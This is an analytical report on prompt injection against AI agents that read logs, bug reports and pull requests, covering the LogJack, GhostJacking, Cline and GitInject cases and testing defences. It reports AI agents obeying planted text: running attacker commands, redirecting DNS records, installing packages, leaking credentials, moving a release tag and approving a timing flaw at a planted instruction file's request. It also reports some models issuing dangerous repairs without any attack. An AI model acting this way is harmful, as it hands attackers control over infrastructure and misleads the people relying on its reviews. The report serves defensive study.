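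The strict definition of a hijack misses some of the harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a planted command suspicious and removed the address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which changes a production setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and none of the 50 control trials. The planted text probably influenced it, although the attack records may just have described problems that prompted more drastic repairs.

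Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 18 per cent of control trials, slightly more than under attack. Much of its rate under attack may therefore reflect a general readiness to intervene. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of control trials. Some of the controls are reports of resolved incidents that list the repairs staff have already made, and a model that repeats those repairs is a danger to live equipment even without an attacker.

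The percentages are also less precise than they look. *LogJack* gives GPT-4o a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44.5 to 60.4 per cent, which is too narrow because the calculation treats all 160 trials as independent. GPT-4o resisted one text in all five trials and obeyed another in all five, which suggests that repeating a text adds little information.

The two Claude models, both from 2026, did best, but in the table, newer or more capable models weren't always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than GPT-4o, which is about a year older, and Opus ran planted commands more often than the smaller Sonnet. Every model named in these benchmarks came out before mid-2026, so the rates don't cover later models.

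### Why open orders fail and repair advice works

The studies seem to disagree about whether models obey injected commands. Pasquini and colleagues had no success with standard prompt injections, and Pandey and Bhujang found that explicitly telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore earlier instructions never made it label a malicious entry benign. In LogJack, however, GPT-4o ran planted commands in more than half of the trials.

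Much of the disagreement comes from how the text introduces the command. The LogJack text that GPT-4o always resisted was worded as an override of the system, while the one it always obeyed presented its command as the fix in a numbered company procedure, which Shah had made up. Both contained a direct command. Devstral 2 also obeyed the second kind of text, explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs". AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses work in much the same way.

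Pandey and Bhujang think safety training explains another part of this, because it has taught models to resist well-known phrases that order them to ignore their instructions. Their simple simulator, based on earlier published results, predicted that such open orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time against a labelling model without defences, but the real rate was zero. In other tasks, the orders succeeded in up to 15 per cent of summaries and 9 per cent of recommendations.

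An obvious injection can backfire on a newer model. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested product recommendations by Claude Opus 4.6. One brand normally reached the top two in 54 per cent of trials, but it never did so in 50 trials after an injection was added to one of its four documents. The three unaltered documents also no longer led the model to recommend the brand. If models treat logs the same way, which none of these studies tested, an attacker could plant an obvious injection in a pump's records to make the model discount the genuine records beside it.

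False authority was the most effective way to get a malicious entry labelled benign. A note that claimed to come from a security administrator and said the activity was approved succeeded in 68 per cent of cases when the model had no defences. A genuine note from an administrator would be a good reason to label strange activity benign, and the model has no way to check who wrote it. The role-playing stories that failed against the operations agents were a different kind of attack, because they asked the model to play a character rather than impersonating a colleague.

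Disguising the text as encoded data failed in every condition, but this result means little because Pandey and Bhujang only put the name of an encoding in front of readable words. Karanjai and colleagues hid the attack more thoroughly by splitting it across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it. The model could still combine the pieces, and the attack succeeded in 76.4 per cent of cases.

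### Summaries and defences

GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable when it wrote summaries. The most effective injected text imitated the end of the log and added a verdict that appeared to come from another program. Without defences, this succeeded in 96 per cent of summaries, compared with 17 per cent of labels and 39 per cent of recommendations. The affected summaries usually omitted the attack, played it down or stated that nobody needed to act. Pandey and Bhujang warn that a monitor looking for an explicit benign label would miss nearly all of these summaries, although the one example they print does call the entry benign.

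This matters for the pump maker because incident reports and release notes are summaries. A forged verdict in a restart record could lead a model to leave a real fault out of the report, and someone who reads only the report couldn't tell that it was missing.

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. The first put each field between tags and told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The third kept the tags but restricted the output to a few fixed answers. The attacks' average success rate over all four wordings and three tasks fell from 26.6 per cent without defences to 17.3, 13.2 and 11.8 per cent respectively. But two of the wordings rarely worked, and an attacker would choose the best one, so the table shows the success rate of the most effective wording in each case.

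| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Tags were most effective against attacks on labels and had almost no effect on attacks on recommendations. False claims of authority succeeded in changing labels 15 per cent of the time with tags alone, and 33 per cent with fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a false claim carries more weight when the model has fewer answers to choose from. But they also describe the restriction as a step applied after the model answers, in which case the increase may come from converting unclear answers into fixed ones.

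The most effective defence in LogJack was only an instruction to carry out no fixes. With it, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2 per cent of trials, though Llama still ran it in 30 per cent. Shah counted only the commands that agents ran, but an agent that runs nothing may still recommend the attacker's remedy in its report, as the agents did in the AIOpsDoom trials. The pump maker's coding agent could then act on that recommendation.

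Commercial detectors did as badly here as they had against the false diagnoses. Microsoft's detector flagged one of the 32 attack texts, and Google's flagged none. An open-source classifier flagged one, along with a harmless control, and Amazon's service doesn't inspect what a tool returns to the model. Shah found that the detectors flagged the same texts when he removed the surrounding log format. Checks on the agent's commands worked somewhat better, because a dangerous command has a recognisable form whatever explanation comes with it. Karanjai and colleagues combined an input filter, firmer instructions and output checks, which cut the attack success rate by 90.4 per cent, to 8.4 per cent.

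### A blocked request that reached an agent

Researchers from Tenet Security, a company that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated log attacks on commercial products at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026, and named the technique GhostJacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the main demonstration, which starts when the attacker sends a request that a Cloudflare firewall is sure to block. The firewall logs the visitor's browser identification, where the attacker has written what looks like a security scanner's report of a fault in the target company's DNS records, the public entries that direct a domain's web and email traffic.

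Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the false finding, changes the DNS records to point to the attacker, and reports the issue as resolved. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet's explanation that the firewall's block "is what carries the attack in". The firewall blocked the requests as intended, but the attack also required an agent with permission both to read the log and to change the records.

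The attack worked in nine of ten attempts against the coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that ran no planted command in 160 LogJack trials. Ten attempts are few, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. The two tests used different harnesses and attacker goals, and Tenet didn't require a word-for-word match.

Probably more important, Tenet had practised its attack. It used one AI agent to write the attack and another as the target, and according to SecurityWeek each refusal "revealed the wording it would accept". Shah wrote his texts in advance and did not adapt them to the models' answers. A low score on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who can practise on the same model.

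Tenet also attacked agents through Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports. A website needs a key to send these reports, and the key is often visible in the page's source code. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. With one of these keys, an attacker can submit a fake error with a fake fix, and the agent then runs the attacker's software. A pump maker that stores one reporting key in every controller would have the same problem, because anyone who buys a pump may be able to extract the key.

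In the Sentry demonstration, the planted fix passed through two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the fake report and returned the fix as its own finding, and a coding agent such as Cursor then trusted Seer. The pump maker's loop has the same weak point where the diagnosis passes to the coding agent. An earlier version of the Sentry attack, which Tenet published in June 2026, succeeded in 85 per cent of controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. That figure combines the three tools and does not identify the models they ran.

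It is unclear how many companies are at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says half of the Fortune 500 are, apparently because about that many use the affected platforms. But a company that uses Cloudflare doesn't necessarily let an agent change its DNS records. SC Media reports a narrower count from Tenet of at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* reports that all the attacks were laboratory tests. Attackers seem interested in the general method, though, since slides from the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference mention real injections aimed at AI-based security analysis.

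Tenet informed the three companies in June. Sentry filtered out one attack string but declined to change how it accepts reports, calling such a fix "technically not defensible" (Callahan, 2026, *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*). Tenet recommends that companies block agents' outbound network access by default and require a person to approve every command. Blocking network access stops the agent from downloading the attacker's software or sending out stolen credentials. It would not stop the DNS change, because the agent makes it through a connection the company deliberately opened, so approval matters more there. Cloudflare (2026) has since described a security service of its own in which ordinary code collects the evidence, models analyse it, and human analysts receive the recommendations.

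### How repetition changes the odds

An attacker who can write to a log can usually do so many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 2 per cent, 100 attempts give the attacker about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 35 are enough for an even chance.

A model with a perfect test score could still be hijacked. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a true hijack rate of 1 per cent on LogJack's attacks, it would still pass all 160 independent trials about one time in five. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

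The formula overstates the danger when attempts resemble each other. An average of 2 per cent could mean that two texts in a hundred always work and the others never do. Picking one of these texts at random and sending it a hundred times would still give only a 2 per cent chance of success, while sending all hundred texts would be certain to succeed. GPT-4o's results on the two LogJack texts were close to this all-or-nothing pattern. A hundred copies in one prompt also count as only one attempt, because the model reads them together and answers once.

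The formula understates the attacker's chances when the attacker learns from refusals, as Tenet's agent did, because p then rises with each attempt. It overstates them if the defender notices the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a separate 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The chance that success comes first is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17 per cent, however long the attacker is willing to continue. Eye Security saw such an alarm in a sandbox test, when the agent OpenClaw detected text planted in its own logs and issued a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of its active LogJack trials. If each attempt had a 72 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the attacker's chance of success would fall below 3 per cent, but only if someone read the first warning and blocked further attempts.

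None of these tests used records from physical devices, and the two security-log benchmarks fed prepared entries to a model. A real logging system may shorten or drop the planted text before it reaches the model. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the same DEF CON, examined which fields get through a company's production system. The pump controller's short records would probably lower the attacker's chance of success on each attempt, but he could try again at every pump whose maintenance page he can reach. If one agent reads the whole fleet's logs, a single success could change the firmware for every pump. The maker can easily reduce the number of attempts by having each controller log the first few failed usernames and after that only a count.

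## The Cline release of February 2026

In the log experiments, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. In February 2026, an unknown person attacked a real product by publishing an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installs. The attacker used a stolen publishing credential, and probably obtained it by planting an instruction in the title of a bug report.

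### From an issue title to a publishing credential

Cline's developers work on GitHub, where users report faults as issues. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to sort new issues and write a first reply. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* describes how a stranger could use this agent to obtain Cline's publishing credentials.

The harness copied each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Khan, a security researcher, wrote a title worded as a tool error, with an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. He tried it on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. Installing the package could run any program Khan chose.

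Claude could do this because Cline had given it a shell and let any GitHub user start it by opening an issue. The job had few other permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code or access the publishing credentials.

The build cache offered a way past those limits. A build cache keeps files that a pipeline would otherwise have to download or build again, such as software libraries, and stores each set under a key. Every job on the repository's main branch could write to the same cache, even if its authors had never meant it to use one. In build-cache poisoning, an attacker stores altered files under a key that a more privileged job will later use. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, so the attacker must first get it removed. GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a cache exceeds its limit, which is 10 GB by default (GitHub, 2025),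 so an attacker can free the keys by flooding the cache with junk data. Khan notes that GitHub used to remove entries only every 24 hours. After a change in November 2025, it removed them immediately, and an attacker could poison the cache in a single run.

Every night at about 2 am UTC, another job built and published a trial version of Cline. It took its libraries from the shared cache and had credentials for two extension stores and for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Altered libraries could therefore copy the credentials. The same credentials worked for production releases, because Cline published trial and production versions under the same names. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but anyone with the npm credential could upload a version without that approval.

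### The model's mistake and the pipeline's faults

| Weakness | Model or pipeline? | What Cline changed |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's title entered the prompt, and Claude obeyed it | Both | Removed the agent |
| The agent had a shell | Pipeline | Any future automation gets read-only access and no shell |
| The agent's job and the nightly release shared a cache | Pipeline | Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache |
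| The nightly credential could publish ordinary releases | Pipeline | Replaced long-lived npm tokens with short-lived credentials for each pipeline run |

Claude mistakenly treated the title of a stranger's issue as a step in its own task, although sorting issues doesn't require installing anything. The title resembled the invented company procedure that GPT-4o always obeyed in LogJack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the package also appeared to come from Cline, because GitHub makes a change in someone's personal copy of a repository reachable through the original's address. Once the installation started, Claude had no chance to inspect the program before it ran.

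The other faults also occur in ordinary software. Cline's *Post-mortem* compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to a shell. A model that was harder to manipulate would have made this route more difficult, but the cache would still have been open to any other job that ran a stranger's code. In May 2026, attackers used such a job against the TanStack family of JavaScript packages, without needing to manipulate a model. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, an automated check ran code from a change the attackers had proposed, and that code poisoned the cache for the release job.

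GitHub's fix is therefore probably the most important. Under GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This rule would have stopped the attack on Cline regardless of how Claude handled the title.

Cline's developers weren't unusually careless. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that issue text flowed into prompts in example workflows from Google and GitHub. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe a similar exploit chain that began with the issue labeller of OpenAI's coding tool.

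### An unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness to Cline privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again on 8 and 18 January and on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and started to replace its credentials.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked their work on an npm management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself after such a change.

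### What the package did

Someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found the main program identical, byte for byte. The only differences were a new version number and a script that made npm also install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's machine. Version 2.3.0 was current for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 am. Cline then deprecated 2.3.0 and revoked the right token.

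Neither Cline nor Khan says how many people installed the release. The usual figure of about 4,000, from Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), counts downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because build servers and security scanners also download packages. Plate's *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly the package's normal traffic. Some of the downloads did lead to installations, since Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installs that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

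Accounts of the harm differ. Cline says it delivered no malicious code, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the package as malicious. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background and would give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the package neither installed nor started that background service, which fits better with the single command it contained. He rated the impact as low. But the impact was low because of the payload the thief chose, and the thief could have used the same token to publish a version that stole every user's passwords.

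### How much of the thief's route is known

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. Cline confirms that the weakness existed and that the exposed token was used to publish the package.

Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found in a public archive of GitHub activity that an account named "glthub-actions" had opened an issue in Cline's real repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's disclosure. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test wording. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces an update in which Khan says he tested only on a copy of the repository. That copy was public, so a stranger could have found the wording there.

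Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed several times in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern as a sign of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had released. The failures suggest that someone poisoned the cache, but they don't show that the attacker captured a credential.

The rest is inference, since no public record shows what Claude did with the issue title of 28 January, and the "glthub-actions" account and its payload have since disappeared. It is also a guess that one person opened the issue, poisoned the cache, wrote the anonymous email and published the package. Bargury attributes the attack to the account's owner with high confidence. He thinks the owner was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the account had just probed a test repository at another company, New Relic. Bargury worked quickly and with an AI tool, and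 Khan had to clarify that several of the accounts under investigation belonged to Khan himself. When Khan first saw the failures, he called the entry point unclear, though he considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious path.

The order of events makes that path likely. Cline had removed the agent by the eighth day after the disclosure, so anyone who stole the token through it must have done so earlier and kept it. This rules out the common account, repeated by Snyk, that someone exploited the flaw on that day.

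### A genuine publisher and an illegitimate release

Nobody at Cline had decided to publish version 2.3.0, but a careful user who looked it up would have found it under Cline's official package name, on the official registry, published by Cline's own account. Those details were genuine, but they showed only whose credential had published the package. For a release to be legitimate, the maker must have decided to publish it and built it from code the maker had approved.

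The one visible clue was that the package came from a user account and had no signed record of its source and build. Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline with such a record, and Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the package because of this difference 14 minutes after publication. Plate explains that Cline had set up publishing through the pipeline but had apparently still allowed the older method of publishing with a token. A recipient who required the signed record would have rejected the package.

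That check would not have caught the TanStack attackers. Their code ran inside the real release job, and the 84 malicious package files they published carried valid records that named the correct repository and job. SLSA notes that the records accurately described where the build took place, but they didn't show that the developers had intended the result.

The pump maker could suffer either kind of attack, because the signature on its firmware identifies only the publisher. If an attacker poisons a cache that the firmware build uses, the altered library goes into the file before the pipeline signs it. The attacker doesn't have to steal a credential, and a colleague who reviews the source code will find nothing wrong with it. Khan advises against using caches in any job that can reach publishing credentials, since a few minutes of build time matter less than the integrity of the release.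 This advice suits firmware particularly well, because a maker that ships a handful of versions a year loses little time by building each one from scratch.

The maker could also separate the right to build from the right to publish. GitHub, which runs npm, introduced an option in May 2026 that holds each new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. With that option on, the stolen token alone could not have released 2.3.0. The pump maker could likewise require a person outside the build pipeline to approve the file before the update server offers it to the fleet.

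### Recalling a package and recalling firmware

To recall the release, Cline mainly published a new version and a notice. The old version stayed available for download with a warning, at least for a while. Users had to check their version, update Cline, and remove OpenClaw with a separate command because the update left it in place. Snyk also advised them to replace any credentials stored on the machine. This takes a developer perhaps an hour, and the computer remains usable throughout.

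The pump maker could distribute a replacement more easily than Cline, which had no list of the people who had installed its package. The maker's server records the serial number and firmware version of each connected pump, so it can send the replacement to exactly the pumps that need it, without waiting for their owners to read a notice.

The replacement has to be installed through the malicious firmware, which could block it or falsely report that it had been installed. Many devices keep a backup copy of their firmware, but this helps only if the running firmware can't overwrite it. The maker may also have configured its pumps to reject older versions, as a defence against the downgrade attacks that worked so well in the AIOpsDoom trials. It would then have to build and sign a new version quickly, using the pipeline that the attacker had just abused. If 2 per cent of 10,000 pumps couldn't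 be fixed remotely, technicians would have to visit 200 of them.

Some effects of a release can't be undone. A motor that has run dry for eight hours may need replacing, even if the pump later gets corrected firmware. A good fix may also have to wait, because a waterworks can't restart all its pumps at once.

These are reasons to limit how many devices receive a release in its first hours. GitHub's update tool Dependabot now waits until a new package version is at least three days old before proposing it, long enough that it would never have proposed 2.3.0. The pump maker could start with 50 pumps whose failure would do little damage and watch them for a week. It would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which Dependabot also lets through immediately. But if the word "security" in a commit message or release note is enough to trigger the exception, an attacker who can influence that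 text can avoid the wait.

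## Live tests of AI code reviewers in build pipelines

Cline's agent only sorted bug reports, but other projects let an agent review code. On GitHub, an outsider who wants to change a project edits a copy of its repository and opens a pull request, which asks the owners to merge the edits. A workflow, which is a set of automated pipeline steps, can then start an agent that reads the proposed code and the outsider's description and posts a review. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

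Researchers also attacked AI code reviewers in real workflows. Most of the models refused a stranger's instructions in a pull request's description but obeyed similar instructions in a project instruction file that the stranger had added in the same pull request.

### Earlier attacks through issues and comments

Security researchers had already hijacked pipeline agents with text in issues and pull requests. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* (December 2025) described workflows that copy a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent with valuable credentials and tools that can change the repository. Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, found the problem at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in the repository of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. On a private copy of that repository, Aikido submitted a bug report with text that imitated an addition to the project's instruction file, and the agent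 published test credentials in the report. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes Comment and Control, a technique Aonan Guan published in April 2026. Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University used pull request titles, issue text and comments to make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards of $100 to $1,337, but did little to change the design. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one command, but its agent kept other tools that a security review doesn't need. Google added protective instructions to the system prompt but didn't change the tools. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. None of the companies published an advisory, according to The Next Web's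 *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so people running older versions may not have known about the risk.

Anthropic's action normally starts only for people with write access to the repository. RyotaK (2026) showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action's permission check also let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. A stranger could use such an app to open an issue whose text looked like an error message with recovery steps. Claude then copied the workflow's credentials into the issue, and the stranger could exchange them for write access. The action's own repository used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action for every project that depended on it. Anthropic fixed the check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report, and worked on related gaps until April. One of these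 gaps was in Anthropic's example workflow, which let any user start the agent and which many projects had copied.

Microsoft (2026) found another weakness in the same action. The action's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox that protected its shell, and could read an API key. Anthropic blocked this within a week. Microsoft began investigating because it had seen injection attempts in public repositories. One was disguised as a request for a diagnostic telemetry feature and led a bot to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page. Microsoft believes this happened in the attacker's own test copy of a project.

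### Real workflows in throwaway repositories

Each of these disclosures showed that a particular attack could work. GitInject lets researchers compare models, routes and defences. For each run, it creates a new public repository on GitHub, installs a workflow with the credentials it needs, and opens the pull request or issue that carries the attack. It then waits for the workflow to finish, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven named attacks against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, five times for each model they tried. Every workflow started the agent without anyone's approval.

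Ordinary code searched for any trace a successful attack would leave, such as a token in a public comment. When an attack succeeded only if the review missed a flaw, a Gemini model read the review and judged whether it had, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

Most earlier agent benchmarks only simulate the tools. To find out how much this matters, the team ran ten attack tasks in three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu), using five models and two kinds of work. They could match 69 of the resulting combinations, which they call attack channels, with a live result. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the live runs, AgentDojo missed 10, and the other two simulators missed all of them.

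Simulated tests miss some attacks that work live because they leave out details of the build machine. When GitHub's standard checkout step copies a project onto the machine, it also stores an access token in a configuration file there. A simulator has no such file, so when the model follows the attacker's instructions and looks for the token, it finds nothing and the simulator records a failed attack. Of the 55 attacks that failed live, AgentDojo wrongly recorded 8 as successful because it didn't reproduce the sandbox and network restrictions that had stopped them.

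InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results in 80 per cent of cases, more often than AgentDojo, but a program that always predicted failure would have scored the same. The miss rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The team picked six of the ten tasks because they depend on the state of a live machine, and the simulators weren't designed for build pipelines. The figures are weak evidence about simulators in other settings, but a pump maker shouldn't trust a simulated test of its own pipeline.

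One attack that the team later dropped is especially relevant to the pump maker because it used a log to change a release. It targeted an agent that reads the log of a failed build and repairs the code. The attacker added a test whose error message contained false deployment steps. When the researchers ran the attack from the repository owner's account, Claude moved the label for version 1.0.0 to an unreviewed commit in all five runs, so anyone who downloaded that version by its label would have received different code. When they ran it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because GitHub withholds information that the workflow needs from changes submitted from an outsider's copy of the repository.

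The researchers dropped the attack because it required write access. The pump maker's coding agent has write access, so a stranger could carry out the attack if the agent copied the stranger's text from a pump's error log into a test.

### An instruction file with the owner's authority

Coding agents look for a file in the repository that explains the project's conventions, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Anthropic's agent reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's reads AGENTS.md and Google's reads GEMINI.md. The attack takes advantage of the order in which things happen:

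1. The attacker adds an instruction file to a pull request, along with the change that the agent will review.
2. The workflow copies the proposed version of the project, including this file, onto the build machine.
3. The harness finds the file and loads it as guidance from the project's owner.
4. The agent reads the pull request and reviews it under the attacker's rules.

Recent models often refuse instructions in a pull request's description, which they receive as user material, but they receive the instruction file as the owner's configuration, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it. A model can't easily treat such a file as untrusted, because a project's real conventions arrive the same way and ignoring them would make the agent less useful.

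The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It covers attacks that steal credentials, reveal private information or corrupt a review.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
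| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Both instruction-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models. When the researchers put the same two attacks in the pull request's description instead, only 4 of the 14 combinations of these seven models and two attacks worked. The models and workflows were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the attacks were placed.

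Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes. They were the newest models from their companies in the test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model, still followed the instructions in both files. The experiment doesn't show whether resistance comes from greater ability, different training or the vendor's system prompt. One attack not shown in the table did work on Opus 4.7. A very long description led the agent into a long, expensive review, which cost the repository's owner $1.11 per pull request but did not harm the software.

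On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs on a model or failed in all five. With so few runs, these results are less certain than they look. If an attack fails in all of n runs, the upper limit of the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate, is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For five runs, this is 3.84/8.84, or 43.4 per cent. An attack with a true success rate of 43 per cent would fail all five runs in about one in 17 such tests. The upper limit falls below 5 per cent only after 73 straight failures. The zero success rates for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but an attacker who can open several pull requests, or practise on the same model as Tenet did, might still get through.

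The team also checked whether small changes in wording would alter the results. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of two attacks in ten ways for each route, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed each version once. All 20 versions in the instruction file worked and all 20 in the description failed, so the result doesn't depend on one particular phrasing, at least for this one model.

Isbarov and colleagues then repeated the two attacks with Claude Code on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked through the instruction file in all five runs on all three platforms. Attacks through the description always failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face they stole a token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face gives the description the same authority as the instruction file, but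 they didn't test this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own AI reviewer.

### A stolen credential and an overlooked flaw

One of the two instruction-file attacks makes the agent look for a credential on the build machine and post it in its review. The credential may be GitHub's access token or, in Google's workflow, the key that model use is billed to. The attack could not get the Google key when the attacker's text was in the description, but all three Gemini models leaked it in every run when the text was in the instruction file.

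GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from an outsider's pull request, so the researchers changed the event that triggers Google's workflow before attacking it. Google documents this change as an option, with a security warning. The Claude and OpenAI reviewers kept their normal triggers, and the paper doesn't explain how they received their own API keys under the same rule, so it's unclear whether an outsider could have carried out those attacks or only someone who could already add a branch to the repository. The attacks matter in either case to a company whose contractors have that access.

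The other attack causes the reviewer to misjudge code. The researchers proposed a module that protects a website against forged requests by checking a secret token. Its comparison took slightly longer when more of a guessed token was correct, so an attacker could try to work out the token from response times. In a code comment, they falsely claimed that the comparison always took the same time. In the pull request's instruction file, they wrote that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and told the reviewer not to flag them. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it wrote that the comparison was fine and raised only unrelated points.

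To steal a credential, an agent has to read something it doesn't need and send it somewhere. The owner can prevent this by keeping the credential off the machine, taking away the agent's shell or blocking its network access. If that fails, the owner can still revoke the credential. None of these defenses works against a corrupted review, because the agent uses only the tools it needs for an honest review and the damage is a sentence left out of the text. No automatic check of the repository can detect the omission, which is why GitInject needed a model and human readers to judge these attacks. Filtering the file for suspicious wording would also be difficult, since real projects have good reasons to limit what a reviewer looks at.

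For software that controls equipment, the corrupted review is the greater danger. Suppose a pull request to the pump maker triples the time a motor may run dry before the firmware stops it. The request also adds an instruction file that limits the reviewer to comments on code style, on the grounds that the hardware team sets all motor limits on a test bench, as is normal at pump companies. The agent suggests a better variable name and approves the change, and the pipeline signs the firmware. No credential has leaked and no alarm goes off, so the company may not learn of the change until months later, when a well runs dry and the motors burn out.

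### What each countermeasure costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request. They also gave the protected reviewers five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to see how much each countermeasure hurt their performance.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still work (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
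|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store GitHub's token on the build machine | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Combine the three measures above | 2 | 4 |
| Refuse to review outside contributions | 0 | 4 |
| Combine all four measures above | 0 | 3 |
| Stop the agent from merging changes | 9 | 4 |

The first measure changes one line and removes no functionality, and the researchers recommend it for every project, whether or not the project uses an agent. It doesn't protect the Google key, which is stored elsewhere. Restricting the tools stopped all the tested thefts, but also prevented the reviewer from doing the one task that needed a shell. The restriction had no effect on the four attacks against the reviewer's judgment.

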